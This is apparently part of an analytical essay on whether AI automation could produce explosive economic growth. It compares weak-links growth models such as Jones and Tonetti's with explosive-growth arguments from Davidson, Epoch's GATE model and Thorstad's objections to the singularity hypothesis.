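The last column shows Baumol's mechanism. With σ at 0.5, the improving input becomes so cheap that its share of spending falls from half to 1%, and doubling it again raises output by only 0.5%. With σ at 2, buyers switch to the improving input, and another doubling raises output by 89%. Forecasters who agree about progress in AI could therefore still disagree about whether the economy will boom, if they assume different values of σ.

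### Growth models with weak links

Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this argument into a growth model in the late 2010s. In their model, production consists of many tasks, and automation moves tasks from people to machines. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, growth can stay steady instead of accelerating, because the tasks left to people take up a large share of spending. Growth can explode if AI takes over all the tasks in both production and research.

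Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fitted a model of this kind to American data. They use an elasticity of 0.3 and call the tasks "weak links", since the scarcest one limits output. In their model, when the share of income going to capital is stable, output per worker grows by about

x / (1 − σ) + growth in people's own productivity + other productivity growth

where x is the continuous rate at which the share of tasks that people do shrinks. They estimate that this share fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, which makes x about 1.7% a year. Automation would then have added about 2.5 percentage points a year to growth, while the other two terms roughly cancel out.

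Researchers often define explosive growth as more than 30% a year. Under the formula, a projection that automation alone will produce such growth has to assume that x rises to about 18% a year, more than ten times its postwar pace, and that investment keeps up.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that growth has come mainly from machines spreading to new tasks. If machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks, American private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. This strongly supports the view that fast progress in a few technologies does little for the rest. But the figure falls to 57% with an elasticity of 0.1, and it relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks machines took over in each period, a measurement Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what they estimated, their minimum estimate of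 how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

They also ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at one group of tasks. If those tasks make up a share s of all costs, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Tasks that machines do with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | up about 1% | up 2% |
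| All cognitive work, one third | up almost a fifth | up 50% |
| Everything except 5% | 3.6-fold | 20-fold |

In the last row, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%. Jones and Tonetti say people may keep doing some work for decades, such as caring for a confused patient with dementia through the night or rewiring an old building.

In the simulations of the future, machines can take over research as well as production. If machines improve at the pace of the private economy as a whole, growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer sector, growth passes 6% by 2030 and reaches 9.6% in 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

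The second simulation assumes that improvement rates stop diverging. Machines for building, nursing and farming would have to improve as fast as computers, although computing technologies have consistently improved faster than most others. The simulation is useful as a high-end scenario, but nothing in the historical record suggests that the rest of the economy will catch up with computing's rate of improvement by itself.

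Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, cites a version of the fast scenario in which growth reaches 13% by 2040, but expects at least 30% by then because machines will take over tasks earlier. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists and people in the AI industry to their views on weak links. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) illustrates the economists' side with the example that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones expects growth to accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

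### If machines take over the bottleneck tasks

A bottleneck creates a strong incentive to remove it, so the cost disease persists only where nobody can automate the slow input. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, that input ends up with 99% of all spending, so a company that automated it would have an enormous market.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) explains why full automation could accelerate growth. Today, doubling the number of machines but not workers less than doubles output. If AI could do people's work, investment could double both machines and labor, which would double output even without new ideas. The larger research effort would also produce new ideas. With Bloom and colleagues' β of 3.1 for the whole economy, doubling research effort eventually multiplies productivity by 2^(1/3.1), or about 1.25. Doubling everything would therefore multiply output by about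 2.5, which leaves more to invest in the next doubling.

This loop can accelerate even when β is well above 1, because it runs through production as well as research. A fixed input such as land could stop the acceleration. If the elasticity of substitution between land and other inputs were one, this would require land's share of costs to exceed 1/β, or about 32%. If the elasticity were below one, land's share would rise as other inputs became plentiful, so land would eventually slow growth however small its initial share.

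*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) similarly finds that in an economy where AI automates both production and technological progress, growth becomes explosive once automation passes a threshold. A forecast therefore depends on whether the economy can reach that threshold, and how soon.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models many research sectors that use one another's results. Automation strengthens two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one sector helps research in others. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, output becomes infinite within six years if AI fully automates software research and just 5% of research in other sectors.

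Because output can't become infinite, the result is better read as very fast growth that continues until something outside the model, such as a shortage of power, stops it. The simulation bases its pace on trends in AI, so it isn't independent evidence that those trends will continue.

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if machines take over tasks fast enough. Their position is closer to Jones and Tonetti's than it first appears, because in both models an explosion is possible and bottlenecks can delay it. They disagree mainly about how fast automation will spread, which can't be determined from a growth model.

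Epoch AI's GATE model, from 2025, is an attempt to derive that speed from investment. One part tracks spending on chips and AI research. A second converts the resulting computation into a share of tasks that AI can do, and a third calculates total output, some of which pays for more chips. Tasks are complements, as in the weak-links models, so those that AI can't yet do hold back growth. But GATE assumes that enough computation will automate every task. More computation may not be enough if caring for patients or rewiring buildings needs better robots, or if customers insist on a person.

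### The historical case for explosive growth

Tom Davidson made the fullest historical case for a general acceleration in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The growth rate of world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. A simple curve fitted to output data since 10,000 BCE reaches infinity by 2047.

He explains this with a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children as output rose. Income per person in the leading economies has since grown by a steady 2% a year. If AI can replace human workers and researchers, higher output could pay for more AI workers and researchers, restoring the loop, and growth could start accelerating again.

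Davidson concluded that growth above 30% a year by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. He also considered stagnation quite plausible, because the number of researchers will grow more slowly as population growth slows, while ideas keep getting harder to find. In a survey he cites, experts forecast on average that world output per person would grow 2.1% a year to 2100, and every expert gave at least a 90% chance that this growth would stay below 5%. The survey had no questions specifically about explosive growth and didn't mention advanced AI, so it is weak evidence about either.

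The long-run curve is the least convincing part of his case. The philosopher David Thorstad points out that a well-known 1960 model extrapolated the world's accelerating population growth to an infinite population in 2026, but birth rates fell instead. Population growth drove much of the historical acceleration in output, so the failure of the population curve is a good reason to doubt the output curve. The feedback loop is a better argument because it describes what would have to happen for growth to accelerate.

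### Thorstad's objections

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) disputes a stronger claim than Davidson's, that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months.

Thorstad thinks a claim this extreme needs unusually strong evidence, and that its defenders haven't provided it. He argues that ideas get harder to find no matter who is looking, just as fish in a pond get harder to catch once the easiest ones are gone. He also expects at least one part of the process to resist improvement, and limited resources and physical laws to slow the rest.

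Thorstad applies this to David Chalmers, who argues that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which means that β in the earlier formula never exceeds 1. Chalmers gives the example of Alan Turing, who could design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. His reply is a strong one, but it doesn't establish the value of β for AI now.

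Thorstad's last objection is that capability grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought at most linear gains in performance. He invited his opponents to name a plausible measure by which capability grows exponentially.

METR's time horizon, introduced the following year, is such a measure. It grew 3.6-fold a year from 2019, faster than the 2.5-fold yearly growth in the performance of leading AI clusters. Companies also trained their models for longer, so the comparison doesn't prove that capability grew faster than the computation used in training. But at least one available measure now rises exponentially. Whether the chess and Go figures show linear or exponential growth also depends on the scale. Each additional 400 Elo points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear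 rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

The objections about diminishing returns and bottlenecks have held up better, because they concern what happens after many rounds of improvement, which recent data can't test directly.

### Two models of intelligence and growth

Part of the dispute is about what drives technological progress. On one model, the thinking ability of individuals is by far the main bottleneck, so machines that think better than people would remove it and progress would speed up enormously. On the other, progress comes from a large network of people, tools, factories and institutions. Individual thinking is then one bottleneck among many, and AI would improve the network gradually, as earlier software did.

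Vinding favours the second model in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*. He argues that even a million times as many software developers would soon run short of hardware and energy. He also cites Naam's example of Intel, which uses its own chips to design better ones, yet has grown more slowly as it has become larger. Intel is a fair example of a feedback loop that didn't produce runaway growth, but people still did much of the design work, so it doesn't show what happens when machines do all of it.

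Vinding thought the rapid growth in computation for the largest AI training runs had stopped after 2018. That claim clearly no longer holds, given the growth of AI clusters since 2019. But he was right that growth in the performance of general-purpose supercomputers had slowed.

Slow economic growth despite powerful computers is a broader but weak piece of evidence for the second model. Computers have been far better than people at calculation for decades, while growth in world output has slowed from above 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. But the weak-links models also predict little acceleration until machines have taken over most tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, a future with explosive growth and a future with permanent bottlenecks look the same for the next 75 years. Evidence about the pace of automation across many kinds of work would be more useful for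 judging which model is right.

### What fast and slow forecasts measure

Forecasts of AI's effects often seem to contradict each other when they are about different claims in the chain.

| Forecast | Quantity | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | a model that trains its own successor | within a year or two of May 2026 |
| Bayesian Investor | economic growth | at least 30% by 2040 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-sector pace | economic growth | 9.6% in 2040 |
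| Jones and Tonetti, historical pace | economic growth | 2.5% in 2075 |
| Experts in the survey that Open Philanthropy cites | growth in world output per person | 2.1% a year on average to 2100 |

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, mostly dates milestones inside AI companies, such as a system that can do the work of the best programmers. Its fast scenarios assume the first three claims, and also that each gain in automation shortens the wait for the next. The Forecasting Research Institute also asks a panel of experts about AI's wider use and effects. Those answers depend partly on how quickly companies buy AI, reorganise their work and win customers' trust, so later dates don't necessarily mean the experts expect slower technical progress.

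Clark's forecast is therefore compatible with Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario. AI might train its own successors before 2030 while people still do most of the nursing and building. The fast scenario is harder to accept because it begins with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the American economy's recent rate.
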